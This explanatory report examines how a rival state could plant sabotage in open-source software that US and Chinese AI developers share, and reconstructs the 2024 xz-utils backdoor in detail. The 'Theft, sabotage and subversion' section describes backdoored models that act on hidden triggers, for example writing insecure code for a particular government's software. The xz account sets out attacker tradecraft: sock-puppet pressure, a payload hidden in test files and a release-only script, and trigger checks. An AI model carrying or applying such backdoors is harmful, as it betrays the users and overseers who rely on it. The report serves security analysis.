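# Sabotage of open-source software that rival AI projects share

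## How rival AI projects come to run the same software

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy, change and build into other products. AI developers in the United States and China both rely on it heavily. They train models on machines that run the Linux operating system, write much of their code with a framework called PyTorch, and install many smaller packages that other people wrote and published for free. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's AI project could try to plant harmful code in this software, but that could also harm its own developers, who probably use the same software.

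Two recent events drew attention to the possibility of sabotaging shared software. In 2024 an engineer came across a backdoor in xz-utils, a small compression package that most Linux distributions include. A backdoor is hidden code that gives its author access or control that users did not agree to. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, is the idea that states could deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Whether such sabotage could work through shared software depends on who makes the software and how it reaches the machines that train models.

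### One training run, layer by layer

Apertus is a language model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. It is an academic project and well behind the frontier, but its engineers published details that companies usually keep to themselves. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, list the software underneath the model and describe what went wrong with it. Training the largest version took about three months and more than six million GPU hours, on as many as 4,096 GPUs at once. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.)

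| Layer | In the Apertus run | Who writes and releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | Linux | Thousands of developers, most of them company employees; Linus Torvalds makes the main releases |
| Network libraries | libfabric and a plugin that connects it to NVIDIA's software | An industry working group; Amazon |
| GPU software | CUDA, NCCL | NVIDIA |
| Framework | PyTorch | Engineers at Meta and elsewhere, under a foundation |
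| Training code | Megatron-LM | NVIDIA, with changes by the Apertus team |
| Python packages | Many small libraries | Individuals, volunteer groups and companies |

The kernel is the core of the operating system, the part that divides memory, processors and devices among programs. It is developed in public, and the news site LWN counts who contributes. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) lists 2,362 developers and 225 known employers for version 7.0, which Torvalds released in April 2026. Intel's staff wrote 10.8% of the changes, Google's 7.5% and Huawei's 2.0%, slightly more than NVIDIA's. People whose employer LWN could not identify wrote the largest share, 11.7%. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3, six months later, had 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors.

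Anyone may propose a change to Linux, and many strangers do, but a change enters only when a maintainer accepts it. A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept changes to a project or publish its releases. Fewer people have that authority than propose changes. In LWN's 2025 figures for version 6.15, maintainers at Meta handled one change in eight and maintainers at Google about one in ten. It is harder to establish how closely anyone reads a given change. In version 7.0, 54% of the changes carried a tag naming a reviewer. The rest had no such tag, although a maintainer still had to accept them.

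System libraries sit above the kernel and hold shared code for routine jobs such as opening files, compressing data and using the network. The Apertus team ran its training inside containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. It got most of its system libraries ready-made by building those containers from a PyTorch container that NVIDIA publishes. PyTorch supplies the mathematics of neural networks, so researchers don't have to write the chips' instructions themselves. It began at Facebook, now Meta, and a foundation within the Linux Foundation has governed it since 2022. Some other projects use Google's JAX instead. Megatron-LM runs on top of PyTorch and spreads the training of one model over thousands of GPUs.

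An upstream project writes and releases software that others copy, package or build on, so NVIDIA was upstream of the Apertus team, and the team was downstream of NVIDIA. The terms are relative. NVIDIA is itself downstream of PyTorch, which it includes in its bundle, so a change to PyTorch can reach a Swiss supercomputer without anyone in Switzerland choosing it. Many sites use such bundles with little or no change. *Sarus Suite* (2026), a paper on container software for supercomputers, describes test runs on up to 1,024 GPUs that used NVIDIA's bundle instead of a version rebuilt for the site.

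Not all of this software is open source. CUDA, the software that programs use to run on NVIDIA's chips, is largely closed, so outsiders cannot propose changes to it or read most of its code. Rival projects may still share it, but an attacker would have to get inside NVIDIA to alter it.

Accidental faults in upstream software disrupted the Apertus run several times, and they give some idea of what a deliberate fault could do. One, in an NVIDIA library that prepares code for the GPU while a program is running, crashed jobs as they started. The crashes were nearly certain at full scale but hard to reproduce in tests, and the engineers at first blamed their own application. Another fault, in Megatron-LM, delayed the calculation of some gradients, the quantities by which training adjusts a model, and made large runs unstable late in training. The engineers traced both faults, but one designed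 to escape notice would presumably have taken them longer to find.

The oldest fault was in Linux itself and made machines crash often during long jobs. Kernel developers had repaired it in 2022, but when training began in 2025, the newest kernel that the supercomputing centre had validated for its machine still contained it. This is an example of adoption lag, the time between an upstream release and its use on the relevant machines, which for an attacker are the rival's. Lag varied greatly within this one project. The kernel was more than two years behind on that repair, while the team moved from NVIDIA's January 2025 bundle to its March 2025 bundle during the campaign. A long lag mostly hinders an attacker, because planted code may sit in public for years before it reaches a useful target, but the lag also delays the code's removal after it arrives.

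### The packages around the framework

The outermost layer contains the most software. Python programmers rarely write all the code they need. They download packages from PyPI, the main Python package registry (a public service from which developers download released software). Each package may need others, which need others in turn. A program's dependencies are all the software it needs to be built or to run, whether directly or through other dependencies.

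AI packages can have many more dependencies than other packages. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, a Hugging Face package that many developers use to load and train language models, and 14 for requests, a very common package for fetching web pages. None of the PyPI packages from the popular Linux projects it examined had more than 150. The count for requests includes packages that only its own developers need, and if the count for transformers does too, an ordinary installation brings in fewer than 305.

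*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) counted 388 distinct packages from outside Python's standard library across many open-source language-model projects. This total does not show how many packages any single project installs.

The number of people who maintain a program's dependencies matters as much for security as the number of packages. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), a study of how to do without outside packages, also counts the distinct PyPI accounts behind a program's dependencies, because whoever takes over one of those accounts could insert code into every program that depends on its packages. Python offers little protection against such code. Gao and colleagues point out that a package can read and change the variables of other packages in the same program, so a minor utility has much the same access as the framework. They add that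 nobody expects the maintainers of such packages to have a strong background in security.

### A commons with few paid caretakers

People often describe this software as a commons, a resource that many people may use and that no single user has to maintain. Downloads don't wear out a program the way grazing wears out a shared pasture, but the labour needed to repair the program, answer reports and judge proposed changes runs short.

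The kernel is better off than most projects in this respect. Corbet attributes only 4.2% of the changes in version 7.0 to people with no employer behind the work, so companies pay for most of it. Even so, kernel maintainers said in 2026 that they were "completely overwhelmed" by the flaws AI tools were finding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

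Small packages have far fewer resources. Maintenance is often unpaid, and donations have not reliably led to more development work, according to *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), a study of PyPI. There is some public funding, for instance from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. Even popular projects get abandoned. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a paper on how software communities govern themselves, cites research which found that developers had abandoned 16% of 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. New core developers later revived 128 of the abandoned projects, but 187 stayed abandoned. Attackers can exploit a tired or absent maintainer, because the project needs help and has little means of checking who offers it.

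A fix to shared open-source software reaches everyone who uses it. When the Apertus engineers and their industry partners traced slow communication between machines to libfabric, the fix went into version 2.2, which any other AI project, including a competitor, can download. Damage spreads the same way, and *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) reports that one neglected dependency can affect thousands of projects.

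A registry normally gives the same file to everyone who requests a given release, so a state that wants to hurt only one rival cannot single it out just by publishing bad code. The code itself must select the victim through a trigger condition, a test that makes it act only on chosen machines, for chosen users or during chosen work. If the test is too loose, the attacker suffers blowback, meaning harm to itself, its companies or its allies.

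### Theft, sabotage and subversion

People who plant code in AI software may have different aims. The most familiar is theft, especially of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes theft from tampering and divides tampering into two kinds. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run. In model subversion, the attacker gives the model hidden behaviour that serves the attacker's interests. For example, a coding model might write insecure programs whenever it recognises the software of an American government agency. Banerjee argues in an earlier essay that a developer could guard its weights perfectly and remain exposed to both kinds of tampering.

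Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with poisoned training data. They leave aside bugs planted in training infrastructure to slow a project down, but call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China. Shared software is one way to deliver such bugs. Sabotage in the broad sense is therefore deliberate damage to a project's results, speed or equipment. It includes making a cluster crash repeatedly, even if the model it eventually produces is sound.

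Planted code that steals has to send data out, and defenders watch for unexpected network traffic, whereas code that sabotages can work without contacting its author. Gao and colleagues similarly note that code that weakens a model's resistance to attack need not show any of the behaviour that conventional security tools look for. Subversion is probably the hardest of the three aims to achieve through a general-purpose library, since the code would have to push what the model learns in one particular direction.

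Sources disagree somewhat about how easily a victim would notice sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne consider model sabotage relatively easy to detect, because developers monitor performance and run benchmarks. In a separate essay, Banerjee is more cautious, arguing that some attacks could harm a model in real use without lowering its benchmark scores, and that developers who do see a drop may struggle to find the cause. The Apertus engineers' experience suggests that the cause can indeed be hard to find. They saw large swings in training speed early on, which turned out to involve storage, drivers and the network together.

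It is unclear whether anyone has started doing this. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia, an American national laboratory, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers are moving from break-ins and theft toward slowing AI systems down or making them less accurate. But the one completed attack on a framework's software that they describe in detail, against PyTorch users in 2022, was a theft of data. A backdoor such as the one in xz-utils provides access that an attacker could use to steal data, slow a system down or make it less accurate, and finding the backdoor does not reveal which its author intended.

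The public record is also a skewed sample. Banerjee notes that victims of sabotage dislike admitting it and attackers have no reason to advertise it, so the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about. Known cases are still the best evidence available, and the same three questions apply to each. Could the attacker get code past the maintainers and, after any adoption lag, onto the rival's machines? Could that code harm the rival and spare the attacker? How long would it stay hidden from the rival's engineers and from the wider public? If outsiders found and disclosed it, every downstream user could remove it.

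## How far Chinese and American AI projects depend on the same code

Whether planted code would also harm the attacker's own projects depends first on how much software the two sides share. Chinese developers disclose more about the software they use than American developers do, because they release many of their leading models with downloadable weights, a technical paper and some of the code. These releases suggest a large overlap with American projects. The overlap is smallest in the software closest to the chip, where developers gain the most speed by writing their own.

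### What Chinese developers run

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, has replaced an unusual amount of the common software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper on its model of that name, says that the model's design would ordinarily have needed hundreds of separate PyTorch operations, most of which the engineers replaced with their own GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation on the chip, and is unrelated to the Linux kernel. The engineers wrote these kernels in TileLang, an open-source language that began largely at Peking University. They also replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for multiplying matrices, with their own open library, DeepGEMM.

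DeepSeek made the change for engineering reasons. It wanted results that matched bit for bit between training and use, but with cuBLAS, the result for a given piece of text can differ in its last digits depending on what else the chip is processing in the same batch. The change also matters for security, because a fault planted in PyTorch's standard operations would affect less of DeepSeek's arithmetic than that of a developer who still relies on them. Engineers who expect identical bits from a repeated calculation are also more likely to notice if something altered it.

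However, the new kernels have their own dependencies. DeepSeek's engineers built Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research, into TileLang's compiler to check the arithmetic behind memory addresses. The code that launches the kernels uses TVM-FFI, part of a compiler project that began at the University of Washington. DeepSeek has therefore replaced some shared software with other shared software, which probably has fewer users to find its faults. The busiest part of the system does at least contain little code now. In a later model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most layers need only 15 GPU kernels to read a prompt and 11 to generate text.

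Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, along with attention kernels, a communication library and tools for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot writes its own fast routines, but the attention kernels use CUTLASS, an open-source library that the American company NVIDIA makes for writing such code, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

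Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open models, stays closer to the common framework, PyTorch. It has run PyTorch at scale for years on several kinds of chip. According to the PyTorch Foundation, Alibaba maintains its own distribution, which closely tracks the upstream version. Its Qwen infrastructure team serves the models with Karmada, a multi-cluster management tool that Huawei helped start. Karmada extends Kubernetes, which came from Google.

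Smaller projects often use the common software as it comes. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) gives an unusually full list, for training Qwen3.5 models on up to 128 of NVIDIA's H20 chips, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market:

- verl, a training framework that engineers at ByteDance released
- Ray 2.46, which spreads work across machines and began at Berkeley
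- PyTorch 2.7.1 and NVIDIA's CUDA 12.8
- Transformers 5.10.4, from Hugging Face
- FlashAttention 2.8.1, which began at Stanford
- vLLM, for serving the finished models, also from Berkeley

The list also shows that one project can be much slower to adopt new releases of some libraries than of others. PyTorch 2.7.1 came out in June 2025, more than a year before the paper, while the Transformers release was recent. Code planted in both libraries in early 2026 would not have reached this project through PyTorch, but it might have through Transformers.

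Other work on H20 chips combines the same components differently. One training task in *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to speed up training systems, uses a Qwen model, a verl recipe, NVIDIA's Megatron for training and vLLM for generating text. This stack would be hard to classify as either Chinese or American.

### What American developers disclose

The leading American companies have named the frameworks and chips they use, but seldom the packages or versions. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, and it publishes Triton, an open-source language for GPU kernels. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic has said it runs Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. It is harder to tell how far any of them has rewritten the software layers beneath the frameworks, as DeepSeek did.

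Smaller American developers and chip companies publish more, and they use Chinese software. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA, describes training Alibaba's Qwen3 models with verl, a framework from ByteDance. Training the largest model used 128 GPUs.

Chinese code can also reach American companies through an American project such as vLLM. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), a study of public code repositories, found that more of them use vLLM than its competitor SGLang. vLLM can call DeepSeek's GPU kernels, including DeepGEMM, so an American company that serves a DeepSeek model may run DeepSeek's code without choosing it separately.

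Work on Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, has passed between American and Chinese developers. The American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024. Engineers at the Chinese company Moonshot then adapted it to large models and released their version in a modified copy of Megatron-LM. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, uses Muon for most parts of its V4 models. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), from the American company Zyphra and partners, cites Moonshot's code, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from another American developer, cites Moonshot's paper. A citation doesn't prove that anyone ran the code, and a developer who writes a new version from a paper doesn't copy any malicious code hidden in the original.

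### Chinese companies inside the upstream projects

Chinese companies also help write and govern the shared software. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 as a premier member, with a seat on its governing board. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined at the top level, each with a seat on the board and another on the Technical Advisory Council. The financial technology company Ant Group joined at a lower level. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) says more than 250 organisations across China contribute to the PyTorch Foundation's projects, which include PyTorch, vLLM and Ray.

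PyTorch Foundation's *Huawei Joins PyTorch* describes the board's work as setting policies, bylaws and direction. A board seat does not by itself let a company accept changes to the code. Huawei's influence over a given change depends more on its engineers' standing with PyTorch's maintainers. Membership is also weak evidence of any hostile purpose, since Huawei has an obvious commercial reason to join. It sells AI chips called Ascend, and most AI developers write for PyTorch.

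Huawei connects PyTorch to its Ascend chips with a plugin called TorchNPU. Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* says that the plugin "fully inherits and reuses" mature features from upstream PyTorch and adapts them to the chip. According to an older version of the plugin's documentation, a user installs ordinary PyTorch with Python's standard installer, then adds the plugin and CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Huawei also warns that incompatible changes upstream can disable some of the plugin's functions, though this warning covers only development versions. If well-meant changes can break the plugin, Chinese projects remain exposed to what happens in PyTorch even when they run on Chinese chips.

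Huawei wants to integrate its Ascend chips even more closely with PyTorch. In September 2026, its head of open-source computing, Fred Li, called Ascend the "first additional platform in PyTorch" and said the company was working toward native development, release and distribution. That would make Ascend easier to use and move more of the code for Huawei's chips into a project where American engineers can read it and propose changes.

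### Chinese alternatives and what they still borrow

China has substitutes for much of the shared software. Baidu released the framework PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Huawei released another, MindSpore, in 2020. Huawei also started openEuler, an operating system for servers. Gitee, which the company OSChina runs, hosts source code much as GitHub does.

Usage of Chinese frameworks is difficult to compare with usage of Western ones. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, counted 4,283 downloads of PaddlePaddle from PyPI in a month, against about four million for Google's TensorFlow. That count is more than five years old and excludes downloads from elsewhere, including the mirrors that many Chinese developers use. The brief also lists fewer than 16,000 downloads for PyTorch, probably because it counted "pytorch", a placeholder on PyPI, instead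 of the actual package, "torch". The figures are weak evidence of which framework people preferred, even in 2021.

Users of any of the four would still depend on shared upstream projects. openEuler is a Linux distribution, so it takes its kernel from the project that Torvalds leads, and it uses the same compilers and system libraries as the rest of the world. Huawei also contributes to that kernel. MindSpore and PaddlePaddle replace PyTorch, but both are Python packages that install NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work. PaddlePaddle also relies on CUDA when it runs on NVIDIA's chips.

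Moving to a Chinese code host changes even less. Gitee stores projects with Git, which Torvalds also created, and a copy of a foreign project on Gitee contains whatever the original contained. Huawei has kept the source of its PyTorch plugin on GitCode, another Chinese host, but it distributes the plugin through PyPI, which an American non-profit runs.

### What China's draft export controls would change

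On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, with public comment open until 15 November. The draft would largely preserve the flow of Chinese code into shared open-source projects. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that new open-source releases would get simplified licensing.

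According to Rong (荣, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model used at least 10^26 operations of computation, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max pass the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but Rong counts it in the top ten. The released versions of all three are exempt from the controls because they are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion parameters, but it is not exempt because it is closed.

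Until the final rules are issued, exporters must register certain transfers in advance. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in its commentary *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases. The account has an interest in reassuring foreign readers, but the companies' releases are easy to check.

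An ordinary fix to PyTorch would meet none of Rong's thresholds for models. But the draft covers high-speed connections between the chips and machines of large clusters, so a new communication library like Moonshot's might need a licence. The controls would let Beijing monitor, and perhaps slow, Chinese developers' contributions to shared open-source code without limiting their use of it.

### Different chips, different code

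Two projects can both use PyTorch and still run different code for the same calculation. When a program uses PyTorch to multiply two matrices, PyTorch checks which kind of chip holds them. For an NVIDIA chip, it passes the work to CUDA libraries, and for an Ascend chip, it passes the work to Huawei's plugin, which calls CANN. JAX instead passes a description of the whole calculation to a compiler called XLA, which produces instructions for Google's TPUs or other chips.

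| Layer | NVIDIA chips | Huawei Ascend chips | Google TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | Linux | Linux | Linux |
| Small Python packages | Largely the same | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Framework | Mostly PyTorch | PyTorch with Huawei's plugin, or MindSpore | Mostly JAX |
| Chip software | CUDA | CANN | XLA and Google's own code |

A fault in the Linux kernel or a popular Python package could therefore reach projects in every column, although each project uses its own versions and settings. A fault in PyTorch could reach projects in the first two columns but miss most work in the third. A fault in the chip software would normally affect projects in only one column.

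A flaw in code for one type of chip may not affect AI systems running on other types. In September 2025, Anthropic traced some of Claude's poor answers to an accidental flaw in the XLA compiler for TPUs. Its copies of Claude on NVIDIA's and Amazon's chips did not use that compiler, so this flaw could not affect them.

Chinese and American projects do not divide neatly by hardware. DeepSeek tested its communication method on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips, and many Chinese developers still train on NVIDIA hardware, so sabotaged code aimed at CUDA users would affect both countries. Ascend chips and TPUs divide the countries more clearly, since few American projects use Ascend and few Chinese projects use TPUs.

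### Whether mutual dependence protects shared code

Some people expect mutual dependence to protect shared software, because a state that damages it also harms its own companies. Lohn turned this idea into a policy recommendation in 2021, advising Washington against aggression that would drive rivals off shared platforms. The argument requires both sides to remain exposed after an attack, which is less certain than that both were exposed before it.

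One side might leave a shared project. The evidence suggests that leaving is practical for GPU kernels but difficult for frameworks. DeepSeek replaced most of its PyTorch operations for speed and consistency. Huawei has owned a complete alternative framework since 2020, yet it still has engineers making PyTorch work on its chips, presumably because its customers won't switch. Nobody on either side appears close to leaving Linux. Political pressure could change this, since the removal of several Russian maintainers from the Linux kernel project in 2024 reminded Chinese developers that they could lose their standing in an upstream project.

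An attacker could also keep using the shared software and remove the sabotaged code from its own copy, which would take much less work than abandoning the software. A company with its own PyTorch distribution, such as Alibaba, can hold back an update or delete a few lines before its engineers use it. Large American companies can do the same with private copies. The technical work is small because the attacker knows where the bad code is.

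Keeping the repair secret is harder, because a government would have to warn its own developers without the warning leaking, and a patch in any public release would show outsiders where to look. It could perhaps protect a few large laboratories in secret, but not the universities, start-ups and agencies that install the ordinary release. The more a state values those users, the more mutual dependence restrains it, though harm to them is only one of the consequences it would weigh before an attack.

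Attackers have the least reason for restraint with code that only the other side runs. American attackers have little stake in CANN, as do Chinese attackers in the TPU parts of XLA. This code is protected mainly by the company in charge, since Huawei's engineers control CANN and Google's have most of the say over XLA's TPU parts. Linux and the small Python packages have users on both sides who cannot easily switch, so sabotage would also harm the attacker's own side. But the small packages often have only one or two maintainers, so an attacker willing to accept some harm at home would find them easier to compromise than anything Huawei or Google controls.

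## The xz-utils backdoor of 2024

The backdoor in xz-utils is the best-documented attempt to exploit a small package's dependence on a single maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan helped with the package for more than two years and became its second maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor just under five weeks later, before it reached most production machines.

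### Two years of helpful work

xz-utils consists of a command for compressing files and a library, liblzma, that other programs call to do the same. Lasse Collin and a few helpers designed its file format between 2005 and 2008. The files come out at about 70% of the size that the older gzip program achieves, and Linux distributions came to use the format widely. Collin looked after the project alone and without pay.

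In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the operation from 1,020 commits (recorded code changes), 307 mailing-list messages and GitHub's logs. They think the attackers chose xz-utils because it was indirectly connected to the software that handles remote logins, and because the project was quiet, with a single developer and about ten active people in its chat channel.

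Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) judges the early ones harmless even in hindsight. Jia Tan's November 2021 change to libarchive, another compression library, looks less innocent because it replaced a printing function with a less safe one. The library's maintainers accepted the change. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues could not establish whether it was connected to the later attack (*On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024).

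In April 2022 a newcomer, Jigar Kumar, began to complain on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were not being accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin answered in June that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens sympathized, added that "the community desires more", and suggested Collin hand over part of the work.

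*Closing the Chain* (2025), a study of three large software attacks, treats Kumar and Ens as suspected sock puppets, false identities that one person or group uses to pose as several people. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases.

The effect of the pressure is hard to judge. In his first reply to Ens, on 19 May, Collin wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. By then Kumar had complained only about a slow patch, and most of the harsher messages came later. Jia Tan's help may have persuaded Collin more than the complaints did. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

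By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly and, by Cox's account, built a first release in March 2023. From that month, Jia Tan also received the reports on xz from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds malformed data to open-source programs to expose errors. In January 2024 the project's website moved to a part of GitHub that Jia Tan controlled.

Nearly all of Jia Tan's work was legitimate. Przymus and Durieux found that it included more documentation and translation than source code, and they point out that such contributions build a reputation without attracting much scrutiny. Collin later reviewed almost three years of Jia Tan's commits and confirmed that eight were malicious.

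### Why the release differed from the public source

Preparations for the backdoor probably began in June 2023, when a contributor called Hans Jansen sent in patches that made xz choose the fastest version of a function each time a program started. The gain in speed was small, but the mechanism later let the backdoor run before the program had locked its internal tables against changes. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them. Jansen has no other known presence online, and it is unclear whether the patches were part of the plan. In July Jia Tan submitted a request that stopped OSS-Fuzz from testing the mechanism, citing compatibility. According to Lins and colleagues, an automated check marked the request as ready to merge because it came from a listed maintainer of xz.

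On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several test files to the project. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and nobody can read such files as text. Two of the new files contained the disguised backdoor. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) observes that changing the library's own source code would have been obvious.

The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. Like many older projects, xz publishes each release as an archive that contains the source code from the public repository and automatically generated build scripts. Distributions usually compile the package from this archive. Since the archive is expected to contain files that aren't in the repository, an additional script attracts little notice. One script in the 5.6.0 archive included lines that extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into the library during compilation.

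Those lines never appeared in the repository. Collin confirms this in *xz backdoor*, a statement on the website of his Tukaani project, and adds that the test files are harmless without those lines. Someone who read all the source in the repository, or compiled the library from it, would therefore not have found the active backdoor. Checking the archive's signature would not have helped either, because Jia Tan had made and signed the archive as a legitimate maintainer. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), no other maintainer reviewed the release before it went out.

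The script also checked where it was running, and inserted the backdoor only when a Debian- or Red Hat-style package was being built for the most common type of server processor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suspected that the restriction to package builds was meant to hinder investigators, who would tend to compile the library by hand and find nothing. This trigger condition could not have distinguished an American laboratory from a Chinese one.

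### From a compression library to remote logins

Administrators mostly use a program called OpenSSH to log in to remote Linux machines, including those in computing clusters. The version its developers release does not use xz, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it is ready. The modification loads a systemd library, which loaded xz's liblzma for other functions that needed compression.

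A library, like a Python package, has the same access as the program that loads it. When the login server started, the backdoor redirected a function that checks cryptographic signatures to its own code. Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, found that the attacker could then run any command on the machine, log in with any password, and keep the logins out of the system's records.

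The attack depended on a modification to OpenSSH that some distributions had made for convenience. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this change, so the infected library could not get into their login servers.

### The private key

The backdoor ran only commands digitally signed with a particular private key. It contained only the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them, so even someone who fully analyzed its code could not have used it.

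Securelist adds that each signed command was tied to one server's identity, so nobody could record a command on one machine and replay it on another. The grugq (2024), a pseudonymous security researcher, relayed another analyst's claim that someone who captured a command could still reuse it against the same server. To capture one, they would have needed to catch the attacker at work.

The login server handled unsigned or wrongly signed messages as usual, with no visible effect. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda pointed out that defenders therefore could not reliably scan the internet for infected servers, because an infected server would answer a stranger exactly as a clean one does. Patrakov (2024) passed on his comments to the same mailing list as Freund's report.

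A key of this kind is attractive to a state worried about blowback. If criminals or a rival intelligence service had discovered the backdoor, they could not have used it against the attacker's own country without the key. The attacker would also choose each victim when using the backdoor, so the code would not need a test to identify the rival. However, not all backdoors that relied on secret keys have stayed under their makers' control.

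The key did not prevent the backdoor's other harms. Every affected machine, in any country, loaded the extra code and suffered the delays and errors it caused, and everyone who had installed it had to clean up afterwards. Anyone who stole the private key could have attacked all the infected servers. A key is also of limited use for sabotaging a cluster that outsiders cannot reach, because somebody has to send the signed command. Code meant to work alone inside such a cluster would still need a trigger condition.

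### Half a second

Freund develops PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and had no special interest in xz. He was running Debian's unstable version, which receives new software first. According to a presentation by Dubex (2024), a Danish security company, he was micro-benchmarking, or timing very small pieces of work. Other busy programs on the machine distort such measurements, and the login server was using far more of the processor than it should have. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory.

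He timed a login attempt with a nonexistent user name, which a server should reject almost at once. It took 0.299 seconds with the older library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The backdoor caused most of the extra half-second by searching the program's tables for functions to redirect.

When Freund started the login server by hand, the delay vanished, apparently because the backdoor checked its environment and stayed inactive. He found a way to reproduce the normal conditions, recorded the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. At first he thought somebody had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, but when he compared the release archive with the repository, he found that the problem was upstream.

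That made it awkward for Freund to decide whom to tell, because bug reports usually go to a project's own maintainers. He wrote privately to Debian's security team on 28 March and then to a closed list for distributions. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0 and 20 days after that of 5.6.1. He wrote in the public message that he was not a security researcher.

Others had noticed problems earlier. Gentoo users reported crashes on the day 5.6.0 came out, though Cox attributes those to an ordinary bug in Jansen's patches. On 4 March, more than three weeks before Freund exposed the backdoor, users of Red Hat's distributions began to see Valgrind errors that pointed to its entry point. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March as a distraction. The next day Jia Tan replaced the two infected test files, giving the plausible explanation that the new ones would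 be easier to reproduce, and released 5.6.1. The errors stopped, and people accepted the maintainer's explanation.

Jia Tan may also have been in a hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, which would have cut the backdoor's route to OpenSSH, and systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. Cox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attackers knew this was coming and sped up their plans. Haste would help explain why such a careful operation released code with noticeable faults.

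### Where the backdoor had and had not arrived

The attackers pressed distributions to adopt the new version. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer three days after the first release. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian for 5.6.1, and more accounts with no other history supported the request. Debian adopted that version two days later. The table draws on Cox's dates and, for openSUSE, on Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025).

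| Distribution | Position when Freund reported the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | Had shipped it, from 26 February and 5 March |
| Fedora Rawhide and Fedora 40 beta | Had shipped it |
| openSUSE | Had shipped it in its continuously updated version |
| Arch Linux, Gentoo | Had shipped the release, but their login servers did not load the library |
| Ubuntu | Not in any finished version; Jia Tan asked for 5.6.1 on 28 March |
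| Debian stable, Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Had not shipped it |

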